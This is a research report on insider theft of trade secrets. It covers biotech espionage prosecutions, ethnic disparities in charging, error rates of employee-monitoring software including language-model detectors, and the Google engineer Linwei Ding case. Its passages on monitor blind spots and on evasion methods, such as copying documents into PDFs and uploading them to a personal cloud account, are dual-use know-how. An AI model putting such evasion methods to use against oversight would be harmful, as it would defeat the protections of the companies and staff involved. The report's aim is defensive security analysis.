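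| A foreign company offers a job | Recruiter's emails, an offer letter | Philips, whose engineers a Chinese competitor approached |

None of the eleven cases contains public evidence that an intelligence service gave orders. An employer would have little chance of finding such orders, but applications and grants produce ordinary paperwork, sometimes in the employee's own mailbox. A job offer from abroad looks much like one from a local competitor.

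### A hospital couple with a company in China

Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple, worked in separate laboratories at the research institute of Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, Zhou from 2007 to 2017 and Chen from 2008 to 2018. Zhou's research included a way to isolate exosomes from as little as a drop of blood. His laboratory needed this method because it studied a bowel disease of premature babies, from whom doctors can safely take very little fluid. According to the Justice Department's *Hospital Researcher Sentenced to Prison for Conspiring to Steal Trade Secrets*, the couple started a company in China to sell isolation kits based on stolen research. They admitted conspiring to steal at least five trade secrets.

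Zhou and Chen had some ties to the Chinese government. Chen received benefits from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which also funded Yunhai Li, and from a state agency that deals with foreign experts. She also applied to several talent programs, according to the Justice Department's *Researcher Pleaded Guilty to Conspiring to Steal Scientific Trade Secrets*. The department did not say how much the benefits were worth, whether any program accepted her, or whether anyone in China had asked for the exosome method. John Demers, then head of its National Security Division, said that Chinese programs had "encouraged and enabled" Zhou's greed. But the department described the motive as personal financial gain, and neither spouse pleaded guilty to economic espionage.

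It is unclear what led agents to the couple, whom they arrested in California in July 2019. The court sentenced Zhou to 33 months in prison and Chen to 30, and ordered them to pay $2.6 million in restitution. They also forfeited about $1.45 million and shares in two companies. Yu Xue, whose start-up had sold nothing developed from GSK's secrets, received eight months. Zhou and Chen had turned a secret into a product, which may partly explain their longer sentences.

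### An application sent from a work account

Haitao Xiang's case is the clearest example involving a talent program. He took the Nutrient Optimizer, an algorithm that advised farmers how much nitrogen to put on their fields, and an algorithm is closer to an AI company's secrets than an antibody is. Xiang, a Chinese citizen with a doctorate from the University of Illinois, joined the seed company Monsanto in 2008 and later worked for its subsidiary, the Climate Corporation. The algorithm's blueprint was an 86-page PDF, according to St. Louis Magazine's *Haitao Xiang was a quiet scientist at Monsanto*. The company told investigators that the research behind the algorithm had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

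On June 2, 2015, Xiang sent his résumé from his work email to a recruiter for the Hundred Talents Plan at the Nanjing Institute of Soil Science, and asked whether the institute could hire him. He called it his "latest" résumé, so there may have been earlier contact. The recruiter replied nine days later that the institute's leaders wanted to meet him. Xiang downloaded the Nutrient Optimizer to his company laptop in February 2016 and went to the meeting in April. Before the trip, he asked a US government scientist for a reference letter that left out the details of his work, because he did not want it to be "potentially used against me by Monsanto".

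In the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Worked at Monsanto Indicted on Economic Espionage Charges*, Demers called this another example of China using talent programs to encourage employees to steal. The timing offers some support, since Xiang downloaded the file after applying and before meeting his future employers. But in the published emails, he offers himself for a job, and the recruiter never asks for the algorithm. His lawyer said his ailing parents had pressed him to come home, which may be true but does not explain why he downloaded the file.

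Xiang resigned on May 25, 2017, saying that he would join his former professor's start-up in Illinois. Monsanto's security staff met the FBI on June 5 and June 8. According to *United States of America v. Haitao Xiang* (2023), the Eighth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, they had found that Xiang had sent confidential information to his personal email account and "packets of information" to a Chinese competitor. They had also found that more than a year earlier he had typed phrases such as "as evidence to accuse me" into Google, apparently while drafting the request for the reference letter, and that he was an associate of Jiunn-ren Chen. Chen, a colleague whom prosecutors never charged, had left for another Chinese seed company in 2016 after allegedly downloading 63 files of trade secrets.

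These facts were connected only after Xiang gave notice, although his application to Nanjing had gone through Monsanto's email system two years earlier. At his exit interview on June 9, he denied keeping any of the company's intellectual property and signed an agreement to that effect. Someone saved the Nutrient Optimizer to a micro SD card between 1:18 and 1:40 the next morning, so Xiang apparently had access to another copy. A few hours later, customs officers working with the FBI stopped him at O'Hare airport, seized the card and let him fly to China. The lead prosecutor told St. Louis Magazine that it would have been naive to assume he had only one copy.

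Xiang was due to report for work under the Hundred Talents Plan on June 12. He ran a laboratory at the Nanjing institute, founded a "smart farming" company, and regularly returned to visit his family in Missouri, where the FBI arrested him in November 2019. In January 2022 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit economic espionage. His new employer belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which made the government link much easier to prove than in the GSK case. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage Conspiracy* gives his sentence as 29 months and a $150,000 fine. Sentencing guidelines had recommended 10 to 16 months.

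### What the official figures count

When Li Chen pleaded guilty in 2020, Demers said that the Justice Department saw China "implicated in around 60 percent of all trade secret theft cases". He did not explain how the department had counted the cases or what "implicated" meant.

The best check on this figure is *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim 2021), a study for the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans. Kim looked for every prosecution under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020 and found 190 cases with 276 defendants. Prosecutors accused 46 percent of the defendants of stealing for people or organizations in China and 42 percent of stealing for American ones. Demers may have had recent years in mind, when the Chinese share was probably higher, or he may have included investigations that never led to charges.

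Both percentages count private companies in China as Chinese beneficiaries, so neither measures recruitment by a government. Only 31 of Kim's 276 defendants were charged with economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign state. Even if all 31 were charged over links to China, they would be only about a quarter of the roughly 127 defendants accused of helping someone there.

That fraction could be too low, though. When the court sentenced Xiang, the FBI's Akil Davis said there had been fewer than two dozen economic espionage convictions nationwide because state sponsorship is so hard to prove. Prosecutors who have a good theft case against an insider may not bother to prove that a foreign state sponsored it.

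The FBI also surveyed 165 companies about economic espionage. Half reported that they had been victims, and nearly all of those attributed it to actors with connections to China. It is hard to generalize from this result without knowing how the FBI chose the companies. "Connections to China" could also describe anyone from a government ministry to a departing employee's relative.

According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2019 report on talent programs, the largest of them, the Thousand Talents Plan, had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. Joining a talent program is not in itself theft. If all 276 of Kim's defendants had been Thousand Talents recruits, which they certainly were not, they would be about 4 percent of that total. Most thefts never reach court, so the true share of recruits who stole something could be higher than prosecutions suggest. Jeff Stoff, a former Defense Department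 analyst, told St. Louis Magazine that nobody can answer the question of scale empirically, partly because companies hide their losses and partly because talent programs can transfer knowledge without breaking any law.

### Accusations that fell apart

In October 2013 the FBI arrested Guoqing Cao and Shuyu Li, scientists who had worked at the drug company Eli Lilly, over information about nine experimental drugs that had allegedly gone to Jiangsu Hengrui, a Chinese drug company. A Lilly executive valued the information at $55 million, and a prosecutor said the one word for the case was "traitor". Both men were US citizens, according to BioPharma Dive. Prosecutors replaced the theft charges with wire fraud charges in March 2014, according to an Associated Press report carried by WOWO, and dropped the whole case that December.

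Lilly had given prosecutors new information less than a month before they dropped the case, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Feds drop case against former Eli Lilly scientists accused of stealing secrets*. A defense lawyer quoted by Mondaq said that the company had changed its position on whether the material was confidential. Cao's lawyer also wrote that a Lilly patent lawyer had changed his original statements, which had helped the FBI get a search warrant. Lilly denied that its lawyer had recanted. The case may still have had some basis because, according to the FBI, Li admitted that he had sent Cao confidential material and tried to delete the emails. But the FBI relied on Lilly to say what was secret, and the company's account did not hold up.

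The case against Xiaoxing Xi, the Temple University physicist, was much weaker. In May 2015 prosecutors charged him with sharing the Pocket Heater with colleagues in China. Xi had signed a nondisclosure agreement for the device, which makes thin films of a superconductor, magnesium diboride. His lawyers gave the government statements from experts, including a co-inventor of the heater, saying that his emails described different devices. Conover (2015) also reports that some of the supposedly incriminating emails concerned oxide films. Magnesium diboride must be made without oxygen, so the heater would have been useless for that work. Prosecutors dropped the charges in September. One of the experts complained that prosecutors should have consulted specialists before charging anyone.

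By then Temple had put Xi on leave and his research had suffered. He sued in 2017. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that an appeals court had revived the suit, though the judges upheld the dismissal of some constitutional claims (Justia, *Xi v. Haugen*, 2023). The ruling did not decide whether his allegations against the FBI agent were true.

These cases came before the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018. Its first priority was trade secret theft, but prosecutors increasingly charged academics who had not disclosed their ties to talent programs. According to Kim, most charges under the initiative did not allege an attempt to steal. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that a significant number of the cases against academics had failed and that 90 percent of all the initiative's defendants were of Chinese heritage. The department ended the initiative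 in February 2022 after complaints of racial profiling, but it did not withdraw its warnings about the Chinese government. Xiang, whose case it had counted as part of the initiative, had pleaded guilty the month before.

Cases against companies have also failed. In 2024 a judge cleared the Chinese chip maker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage against the American company Micron (The Star, *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case*, 2024). A court also overturned the economic espionage counts against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

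The most surprising failure involved titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had made a better production process a national priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, to get it from DuPont. Liew allegedly paid former DuPont engineers for help (Taipei Times, 2012) and signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies in the state-owned Pangang Group. A court convicted him in 2014 and sentenced him to 15 years. The Pangang companies kept fighting the case and went on trial on July 7, 2026. Six days later, the Justice Department dropped the charges for good, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

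The Justice Department gave no reason for dropping the Pangang case midtrial. A former prosecutor called the move "unprecedented and anomalous" in the Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026). The government had belatedly handed over FBI interview notes that it had said did not exist, but the lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026) warned against assuming that this was the cause. Liew's conviction stands, but no jury decided whether the state companies were guilty, even though the case is one of the most detailed accounts of theft on a government's behalf.

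Prosecutors can also drop a case for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In February 2026, defense lawyers for three Chinese scientists accused in a smuggling case at the University of Michigan alleged that the Justice Department had negotiated the dismissal with Beijing. FDD's *U.S. Prosecution of Chinese Scientists May Have Been Abandoned in Negotiations* (2026) suggests that this may have happened, and White (2026), in *China's government intervenes to show Michigan scientists were carrying worms*, reports that the Chinese government helped to get the charges dropped.

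### Who gets charged and who gets convicted

Kim mainly studied whether the government treats defendants differently by ethnicity. Court files rarely record ethnicity, so Kim inferred it from names, which several people checked. Of the defendants with Asian names, 26 percent were either not convicted or convicted only of lying to investigators or a similar offense, compared with 11 percent of those with Western names. The share was about one in three among Asian defendants whom Kim classed as US citizens.

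Kim calls these people possibly "falsely accused", which is stronger than the data allow. As Kim acknowledges, prosecutors can fail to convict guilty people as well as innocent ones. Still, if prosecutors required equally strong evidence before charging anyone, the rates should be fairly close. The gap suggests that they charged some Asian defendants on weaker evidence, though it could also arise because proof is harder to obtain when documents and witnesses are in China.

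Defendants of Asian descent also received longer sentences, 23 months on average against 12 for those with Western names, though the study could not control this comparison for the value of what defendants took. Guo (2021), reporting on the study for MIT Technology Review, wrote that people of Chinese heritage were more likely to be charged. That is true relative to their share of the US population, but a fairer comparison would use their share of the people with access to valuable secrets, and no one seems to have that figure. In 2008, the year Xiang graduated, about 60 percent of American engineering doctorates went to people on temporary visas.

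Kim found that the Justice Department issued press releases about 83 percent of defendants with Chinese names but only 51 percent of those with Western names, a disparity that affects almost any collection of cases, including the biotech ones. The study included 104 defendants with Chinese names and 137 with Western names, so press releases covered about 86 and 70 of them, respectively. Someone who relied on press releases would therefore wrongly conclude that more defendants had Chinese names than Western ones.

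### Nationality or undeclared work

Citizenship is a poor first criterion for deciding which employees a company should look at more closely. Yu Xue was a naturalized US citizen (Roebuck, 2018, *Chinese-American scientist admits plot to steal medical trade secrets*), so a citizenship check would not have singled her out from her colleagues. Kim classed about half of the defendants with Chinese names as US citizens. Screening by ancestry would cover them too, but federal law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and Kim found the highest rate of failed accusations among Asian Americans. Screening for Chinese ties would also do little to identify the 42 percent of defendants accused of stealing for Americans.

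Insiders' activities outside work would be a more useful warning sign than foreign government money alone. In seven of the eleven biotech cases, the insider had a business, a second job or outside funding while still employed, or was already planning a rival company. Yu Xue had Renopharma, Xanthe Lam had JHL, and Sanofi's Yuan Li owned half of the company that sold the compounds. Of the other four insiders, three were moving to another employer, and little is known about the last. Foreign government money appears in only three of the eleven cases, at GSK, MD Anderson and Nationwide Children's.

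This count includes only people accused of theft, so it doesn't measure how common undisclosed side businesses and foreign ties are among innocent scientists. That is a serious gap, because the more common they are among the innocent, the less useful they are as warning signs. Many honest scientists have a side business they never mentioned, and the China Initiative showed that many academics could have an undisclosed foreign tie without stealing anything.

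Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 were born in China and five are stealing. If three of the five thieves are among the 300, the rate of theft in that group is more than three times the rate among everyone else. A review of all 300 would still cover 297 innocent people and miss two thieves. Now suppose that 20 researchers have an undeclared company or second job, and that three of the thieves are among them. Reviewing those 20 would find the same number of thieves and cover only 17 innocent people. If 200 researchers had undeclared outside work, the advantage over nationality would be small, and the company would need to narrow the search to work for competitors.

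Companies can get better information by asking all staff the same specific questions about outside jobs, funding and shareholdings, and checking some of the answers. Staff will answer more honestly if they are not penalized for approved ties and a late correction does not end their career. A false answer is then a stronger warning sign than it was under the China Initiative, when researchers could face prosecution over a form.

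The Xiang case shows that an investigation can rest largely on conduct. Xiang argued on appeal that the agents' background knowledge of Chinese economic espionage amounted to "profiling". The judges held that the agents could draw on their training and experience in economic espionage when they assessed the facts. Those facts included the emails, the searches, the packets to a competitor, the one-way trip to China and an exit interview at which he seemed deceptive. Most of them would look just as suspicious in a U.S.-born employee. Mark Dargis of the FBI's St. Louis office told St. Louis Magazine that the bureau advises companies to watch behavior, not "DNA or birthplace".

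Suspecting employees because of where they were born can also drive away people a company wants to keep. In the foreword to Kim's study, Gary Locke, a former US ambassador to China, recalls the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. American officials accused Qian of being a Communist spy but never charged him, and in 1955 he returned to China, where he helped develop its nuclear weapons. Leading AI researchers can choose among many employers, and foreign talent programs would readily recruit them.

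Declarations are weakest against an insider working for an intelligence service, who might have no company or grant to declare and would lie if asked. Nationality is also a poor way to identify such an insider, because a service can recruit a citizen or use a go-between like Liew, who was American and did not work at DuPont. An AI company that fears this kind of insider has to limit what any one person can copy, regardless of nationality.

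## What experiments and error rates say about monitoring employees

Unlike court cases, experiments can show how often monitoring software misses a thief, because the researchers stage the thefts and know exactly when they happened. Good software picks out most staged thieves, but real thieves are so rare that most of the people it flags in a large company will be innocent.

### From a log entry to an alert

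*elicit* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) describes an early prototype of what vendors now sell as user behavior analytics. Sensors on a large corporate network recorded when someone listed, opened, saved, printed or emailed a file. Most events did not include a user's name, so the software inferred it from the activity just before and after. The resulting dataset had more than 91 million events from over 3,900 people.

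The next step is to establish a baseline of what is normal for a person or role. The ELICIT system compared people with their own past and with colleagues who had the same job, sat on the same floor or worked on the same projects. One of its 76 detectors took the largest number of documents someone had opened in any 15 minutes and calculated how likely that number was, given the person's history. Another flagged printing on a different floor, which was unusual, since about 95 percent of documents went to a printer on the user's own floor.

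Honest employees set off these detectors too, so a single alert is weak evidence. ELICIT therefore combined the detectors' results to estimate the probability that a person was a malicious insider, relying partly on experts' judgments of how often thieves and honest employees do each of these things. Anyone above a threshold of 0.5 was referred to an analyst, who could check the person's job and history before taking the matter further. A lower threshold catches more thieves but flags more innocent people.

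Data loss prevention software usually checks the file and its destination instead of the person's behavior. A rule might look for the word "confidential" in a document being sent to a private email address. Such a rule needs no baseline and can block the transfer before any analyst sees it, but somebody has to write a rule that recognizes the secret, which is easy for a file with a confidentiality notice on every page and much harder for a training method summarized in three sentences of an employee's own words.

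### Staged thefts on real networks

To test ELICIT, a separate team acted out thefts on the same network, using their own accounts. In one scenario a system administrator collected financial reports, and in another a disgruntled employee gathered proprietary documents before leaving. ELICIT's developers knew only the month of each theft. The thieves were active on 19 days in total, and ELICIT flagged them on 16 of those days (84 percent). On an average working day it scored 1,548 people and wrongly flagged 23 of them, about 1.5 percent.

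The test favored the software in some ways. The 19 days came from only six enactments, because the researchers dropped two others in which a wrong computer setting had sent the traffic around their sensors. A company would have to count those two as misses, which means ELICIT caught five of the eight thieves at some point. The actors also kept their thefts separate from their ordinary work, and several collected material on subjects unrelated to their jobs.

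The most worrying result for an AI company is the one recorded theft that ELICIT missed completely. An employee took software from an internal repository over two days, and ELICIT ranked the employee only 149th and 238th among the staff on those days. The sensors had captured the activity, but the researchers had concentrated on documents and written no detectors for that server. AI companies keep many of their algorithmic secrets in code repositories, so a product designed to watch documents could miss their theft.

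MITRE, the research organization behind ELICIT, also ran a controlled experiment on how thieves behave, reported in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009). The researchers randomly assigned 61 MITRE employees, who thought they were testing security software, to one of two roles. Everyone had to imagine being short of money. In one role, they researched a topic in the hope of a promotion. In the other, they had accepted a better-paid job that required them to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. Each volunteer had ten hours on a monitored laptop, spread over a week.

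The pretend thieves handed over an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for the honest researchers. Thieves tended to grab whole documents, while the honest researchers spent time summarizing what they found. Because the roles were assigned at random, the difference probably comes from the intention to steal rather than from the kind of person who steals. But the averages don't show how many of the thieves a threshold would have caught, and the participants were playing a role under a deadline. Xanthe Lam, by contrast, had years, and often took only the few documents that would help JHL at the time.

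*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, describes a much longer test. Their system processed 16 months of real computer activity from 5,500 people, into which an independent team inserted 54 staged cases of theft, fraud, sabotage and other misconduct. In October 2012 it ranked about 150,000 "user-days", each covering one person's activity on one day. These included days from two groups of three conspirators. The best detector ranked a day from one group 17th and a day from the other 13th, so an analyst working down the list would have reached both groups within 17 reviews.

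That result is impressive, but other staged cases ranked much lower, and the researchers identified the best detector only afterwards. They also couldn't measure the false-alarm rate, because they couldn't tell whether any of the 5,500 real employees was stealing.

Tests on real insiders are even rarer. In *Validating an insider threat detection system*, Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues ran their software on old file-access logs from a multinational technology company with 16,000 employees. The company already knew that one employee had misused its files in September and October 2014, and that person had admitted it and faced prosecution. For those two months, the software produced 129,797 alerts about 4,129 people, about a quarter of the workforce.

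The insider's alerts were only of medium severity, while 42,420 others were in the most serious category, so an analyst who started with the most serious alerts would have had to review all of those first. The insider did stand out by setting off twelve different kinds of alert on September 29, which no other employee did in such a short time. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew there was an insider to find and roughly when to look. One burst of downloading could also have caused most of the twelve alerts, so they are much weaker evidence than twelve independent alerts would be.

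### One alert in nineteen

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of them thieves, and its software performs as well as ELICIT. On a day when all five are stealing, it flags 84 percent of them, or about four. It also flags 1.5 percent of the 4,995 honest employees, or about 75. So only about one alert in 19 is right. In general, the share of correct alerts is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of employees who are stealing, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. With *p* at one in a thousand, even a small *f* swamps the thieves. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy.

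The real ratio is worse because ELICIT's rates are daily. The 75 false alerts recur every working day, which makes nearly 19,000 a year, although some will concern the same people. Thieves don't steal every day, and if each of the five steals on ten days a year, the software produces about 42 correct alerts, or roughly one in every 450 alerts.

Analysts can remove some of the false alerts. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced security analysts typically recognize 85 to 90 percent of real threats and reject 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. If they did equally well with insiders, they would reduce a day's alerts from four correct and 75 false to between three and four correct and 15 to 22 false. Roughly one in seven to one in five of the remaining alerts would then be correct. Those rates come from general security alerts, though, and an insider reading files they are allowed to read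 may be harder to judge than a hacker guessing passwords.

The workload is manageable. Maloof and Stephens report that analysts could quickly clear the people ELICIT had wrongly flagged, and at ten minutes per alert, two analysts could get through 75 in a day. The greater danger is that analysts who have cleared hundreds of innocent people will clear the thief by mistake.

### Simulated companies with too many thieves

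Most published detectors have never been tested on a real company's logs. Researchers usually test them on data that Carnegie Mellon's CERT program generated to imitate an office. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), the popular version r4.2 contains 1,000 employees and almost 33 million activities, of which 7,316 are malicious. Those malicious activities belong to 70 employees, or 7 percent of the workforce. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes this version as "dense" with insiders. If 7 percent of staff were stealing, about 81 percent of alerts from a detector with ELICIT's error rates would be right, compared with 5 percent for the same detector in the example above.

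Accuracy, another common measure, is even less informative. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99.98 percent of the activities in r4.2 correctly.

Newer systems use language models to read the logs. Li, Zhu and colleagues (*RedChronos*, 2025) designed one for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, in which several models vote on whether a log entry is malicious. It detected 98.7 percent of the malicious samples in r4.2 and wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of the normal ones. But the researchers had cut the normal samples to fewer than 20,000. If the same rates held for all of r4.2's activities, the system would raise about 720,000 false alarms, and only one alert in 100 would be right. Xiaohongshu has deployed the system and estimates that it reduces manual log review by about 90 percent, but the company did not report catching an insider with it.

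A language model can also take over some of the analyst's work. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulation of a large technology company, with attacks that included the theft of model weights. A model that reviewed alerts removed 90 percent of the false positives but also discarded 31 to 44 percent of the attacks it was shown. Canale got better results by sending the most serious alerts straight to human analysts and having Gemini 4 review the rest. This arrangement found 61 percent of attacks, with about six false positives a day in a simulated company of 200 people.

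The system Canale tuned found only 17 percent of attacks of kinds held back during tuning. Real companies also tune their systems, often by adding exceptions for activity that turned out to be harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist, so a system may raise fewer alerts every year while its blind spots grow. On real login records containing a staged attack, Canale's detectors found the attackers only once while staying within ten false positives a day.

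Other researchers have built new test data. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used language models to write fictional system logs, because privacy makes real ones hard to obtain, and then to find the 1 percent that showed an insider threat. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) simulated a company with three insiders and tested ten models on 51 days of its records. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed by a factor of about 100 in their rate of false alarms at the first stage. Flynt also cites a comparison in which existing detectors scored 0.99 out of 1 on CERT's data but averaged 0.83 on a newer simulation.

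Language models have improved greatly since ELICIT, but the evidence that they catch trusted employees is no stronger. None of these evaluations reports catching a known, real insider.

### Fewer people or more evidence

A company can reduce false alarms by closely monitoring fewer people. If it watches only the 100 employees who have access to model weights, software with ELICIT's error rate will wrongly flag one or two people a day, few enough for an analyst to investigate each one thoroughly. The company can also act only when two different signals point to the same person, such as an unusual download and a connection to a competitor. The table shows the effect of each option on a day when every thief is active.

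| Who is monitored | Signals required | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff, 5 thieves | One | 4.2 | 75 | 5% |
| 100 staff, 5 thieves | One | 4.2 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 100 staff, 1 thief | One | 0.84 | 1.5 | 36% |
| 100 staff, thieves as rare as elsewhere | One | 0.08 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 5,000 staff, 5 thieves | Two, independent | 3.5 | 1.1 | 76% |
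| 5,000 staff, 5 thieves | Two, often with the same innocent cause | 3.5 | 15 | 19% |

Closely monitoring only 100 of the 5,000 employees certainly reduces the workload, but it makes an alert more likely to be right only if thieves are more common in that group. That is plausible because those employees have access to something worth stealing, but nobody knows by how much. If thieves are just as rare there as in the rest of the company, one alert in 19 is still right. The drawback is that the company watches the other 4,900 less closely, and some of them may know algorithmic secrets.

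Requiring two signals makes a much bigger difference. If both have ELICIT's error rates and are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging an honest employee falls from 1.5 percent to 0.0225 percent, or about one in 4,400, and the detection rate falls from 84 to 71 percent. But signals are rarely independent. Someone with a deadline downloads more files and works later at night. If a fifth of the honest employees who trigger the first signal also trigger the second, there are 15 false alerts a day instead of one, as in the last row.

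In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) tested insider detection on part of CERT's r4.2 data, which they mistakenly describe as coming from a real enterprise. A system of simple rules found every insider but produced about 80 false positives a day. A version that required several kinds of evidence produced about six a day but found only 81 percent of the insiders.

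That trade is less attractive than it looks because the data again contains too many thieves. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 252 users, 70 of them insiders. If that was the group, the stricter system still flagged about 42 of the 182 innocent users at some point in 501 days. At that rate, it would flag more than 1,000 innocent people in a company of 5,000.

Requiring several kinds of evidence also delays alerts. In a separate simulation by Kausar and colleagues, it raised the average time to a confirmed alert from about 20 steps to 53. A thief could finish copying model weights in that time. Kausar and colleagues recommend immediately blocking the riskiest actions or requiring extra authentication for them, and keeping the slower process for investigations. Some insiders never produce a second signal. One of Flynt's three was merely careless and left a password in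 a piece of code, which a two-signal rule could not catch.

### Taking only what the job allows

Behavior analytics detects thieves by how their recorded activity differs from everyone else's. If a thief's activity looks exactly like an honest colleague's, no threshold can separate them. The software will flag both at the same 1.5 percent rate, and one alert in 1,000 will be correct, which is no better than picking employees at random.

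ELICIT's designers looked for people who strayed outside their duties. This can catch an accountant who starts reading about aircraft, but not a researcher who copies the training code they work on every day. Access rules have the same weakness, as Caputo, Maloof and Stephens note in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets*.

A long theft can also become part of the baseline, the record of activity that monitoring software treats as normal. Agrafiotis and colleagues used seven days of activity as their baseline and acknowledged that those days might already contain malicious behavior. Lam downloaded documents for JHL for years, so software that used her 2015 activity as its baseline would have treated some of those downloads as normal.

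Some companies plant decoy files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical study of decoys, finds that how much evidence a company should require before acting depends on how it weighs the harm of a theft against the harm of falsely accusing an honest employee. Decoys work well for catching someone who is exploring, but a thief who takes only their own project's files doesn't need to explore.

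Such a thief does something unusual for the job only when moving the information out. Data loss prevention software is therefore more likely than behavior analytics to catch a thief who sends a file, but neither can catch one who describes the method in person.

### What monitoring does to honest employees

Administrative staff made up 10 percent of ELICIT's users but accounted for 39 percent of the false alarms, because their ordinary work involved many files from many departments. Engineers who maintain an AI company's servers might also trigger a disproportionate share.

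A monitoring score can also reflect an employee's position and personality. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examined a language model that processes a written record of each employee's day, including a description of these traits, and gives high scores to days it predicts poorly. The model ranked an insider's incident days above the same person's normal days in 68 percent of comparisons when the whole record was scored, and in 85 percent when only the person's actions were scored. Companies should therefore ask vendors what goes into a score, especially since prosecutors have accused Chinese American scientists on weak evidence.

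Even a false alert can have consequences. Agrafiotis and colleagues note that some organizations may have a legal duty to follow up every alert, including those from a system still being tested. Angdembay cites CERT guidance that separates detecting an anomaly from investigating it and emphasizes confidentiality. If managers hear about every alert, an employee's reputation could suffer because a busy week triggered one.

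Some employees dislike monitoring enough to refuse it. The volunteers in MITRE's experiment refused to have monitoring software installed on their usual laptops, so the researchers had to lend them separate ones. AI researchers may object at least as strongly.

Monitoring also affected the behavior of the volunteers, all of whom had agreed to it. Those playing thieves showed significant signs of trying to avoid it and went on stealing, while those playing honest employees did not show such signs. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, has tried to use this reaction to detect spies. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* gives the example of a message suggesting that certain file searches may be noticed. An honest employee will probably ignore it, but a spy may abruptly stop searching, which would interrupt the theft and expose the spy.

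In the MITRE experiment, participants used a borrowed laptop for a week, which is too short to show how permanent monitoring affects trust. Monitoring could plausibly backfire, since people who feel their employer treats them as suspects may become less loyal. Honest employees may also stop reporting colleagues' odd behavior if a report seems likely to set off a harsh investigation. Such reports can matter, as a colleague's tip exposed Lam. On the other hand, some staff may welcome monitoring that protects years of their own work. The experiment did not measure any of these effects.

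Supportive management could replace or supplement monitoring. Maloof and Stephens observe that malicious insiders are often disgruntled, so a better working environment could reduce the threat. Treating people fairly can work before a theft starts, accuses nobody, and applies equally to insiders who would steal only what their jobs let them access. Among the biotech insiders, it might have worked best with Yunhai Li, who took MD Anderson's data partly because he did not expect to be allowed to continue the research from China.

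Many thieves are not disgruntled. Yu Xue wanted to build her own company, and Lam had worked at Genentech for 27 years before she began helping JHL. Better management would probably have done little to stop either of them. Disgruntled employees are also far more common than thieves, so a manager who treats every complaint as a warning sign will mostly suspect innocent people, which is the same base-rate problem the software has.

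Automating the search for grievances can also undermine it. PRODIGAL included a detector for angry or threatening language in emails and messages, and Flynt's simulation treats a change of tone as a possible sign of an insider. Threats deserve attention, but staff who know that software scans their messages for resentment will probably complain less where managers can hear them. A manager who learns of a grievance by talking to staff can still act on it.

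## Insider cases at AI companies

Google logged its employees' file transfers and ran software to detect suspicious activity, but one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, copied confidential files to a personal account for almost a year, apparently without anyone noticing. Ding's is the only one of these AI cases that a jury has examined, and the others rest on accusations.

### Eleven months of uploads

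Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs) run efficiently in the company's AI data centers. The job gave him authorized access to documents about the hardware and software there, including designs for tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips, and for the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These documents are closer to algorithmic secrets than to weights, because they would help a rival train its own models but contain no trained model.

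Ding copied the contents of Google documents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates the first of these uploads to May 21, 2022, and the last in the series to May 2, 2023. Prosecutors said that this method helped him avoid immediate detection, but they did not say which control it bypassed.

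The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 files, and the revised indictment counted more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

That is about 110 documents a month, far more than Yu Xue's five or fewer at GSK but far fewer than the 3,000 a day that Pfizer's software detected. The uploads may also have been less conspicuous because they went to Google Cloud, one of the company's own products, which many of its engineers presumably use every day.

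On June 13, 2022, 23 days after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a start-up in China, showing that Rongshu had offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. At the end of October he went to China for almost five months, where he helped Rongshu seek investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He didn't tell Google about either company. His employment agreement forbade competing work, but Google relied on him to comply, as Genentech had with Xanthe Lam.

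### One alert and a false statement

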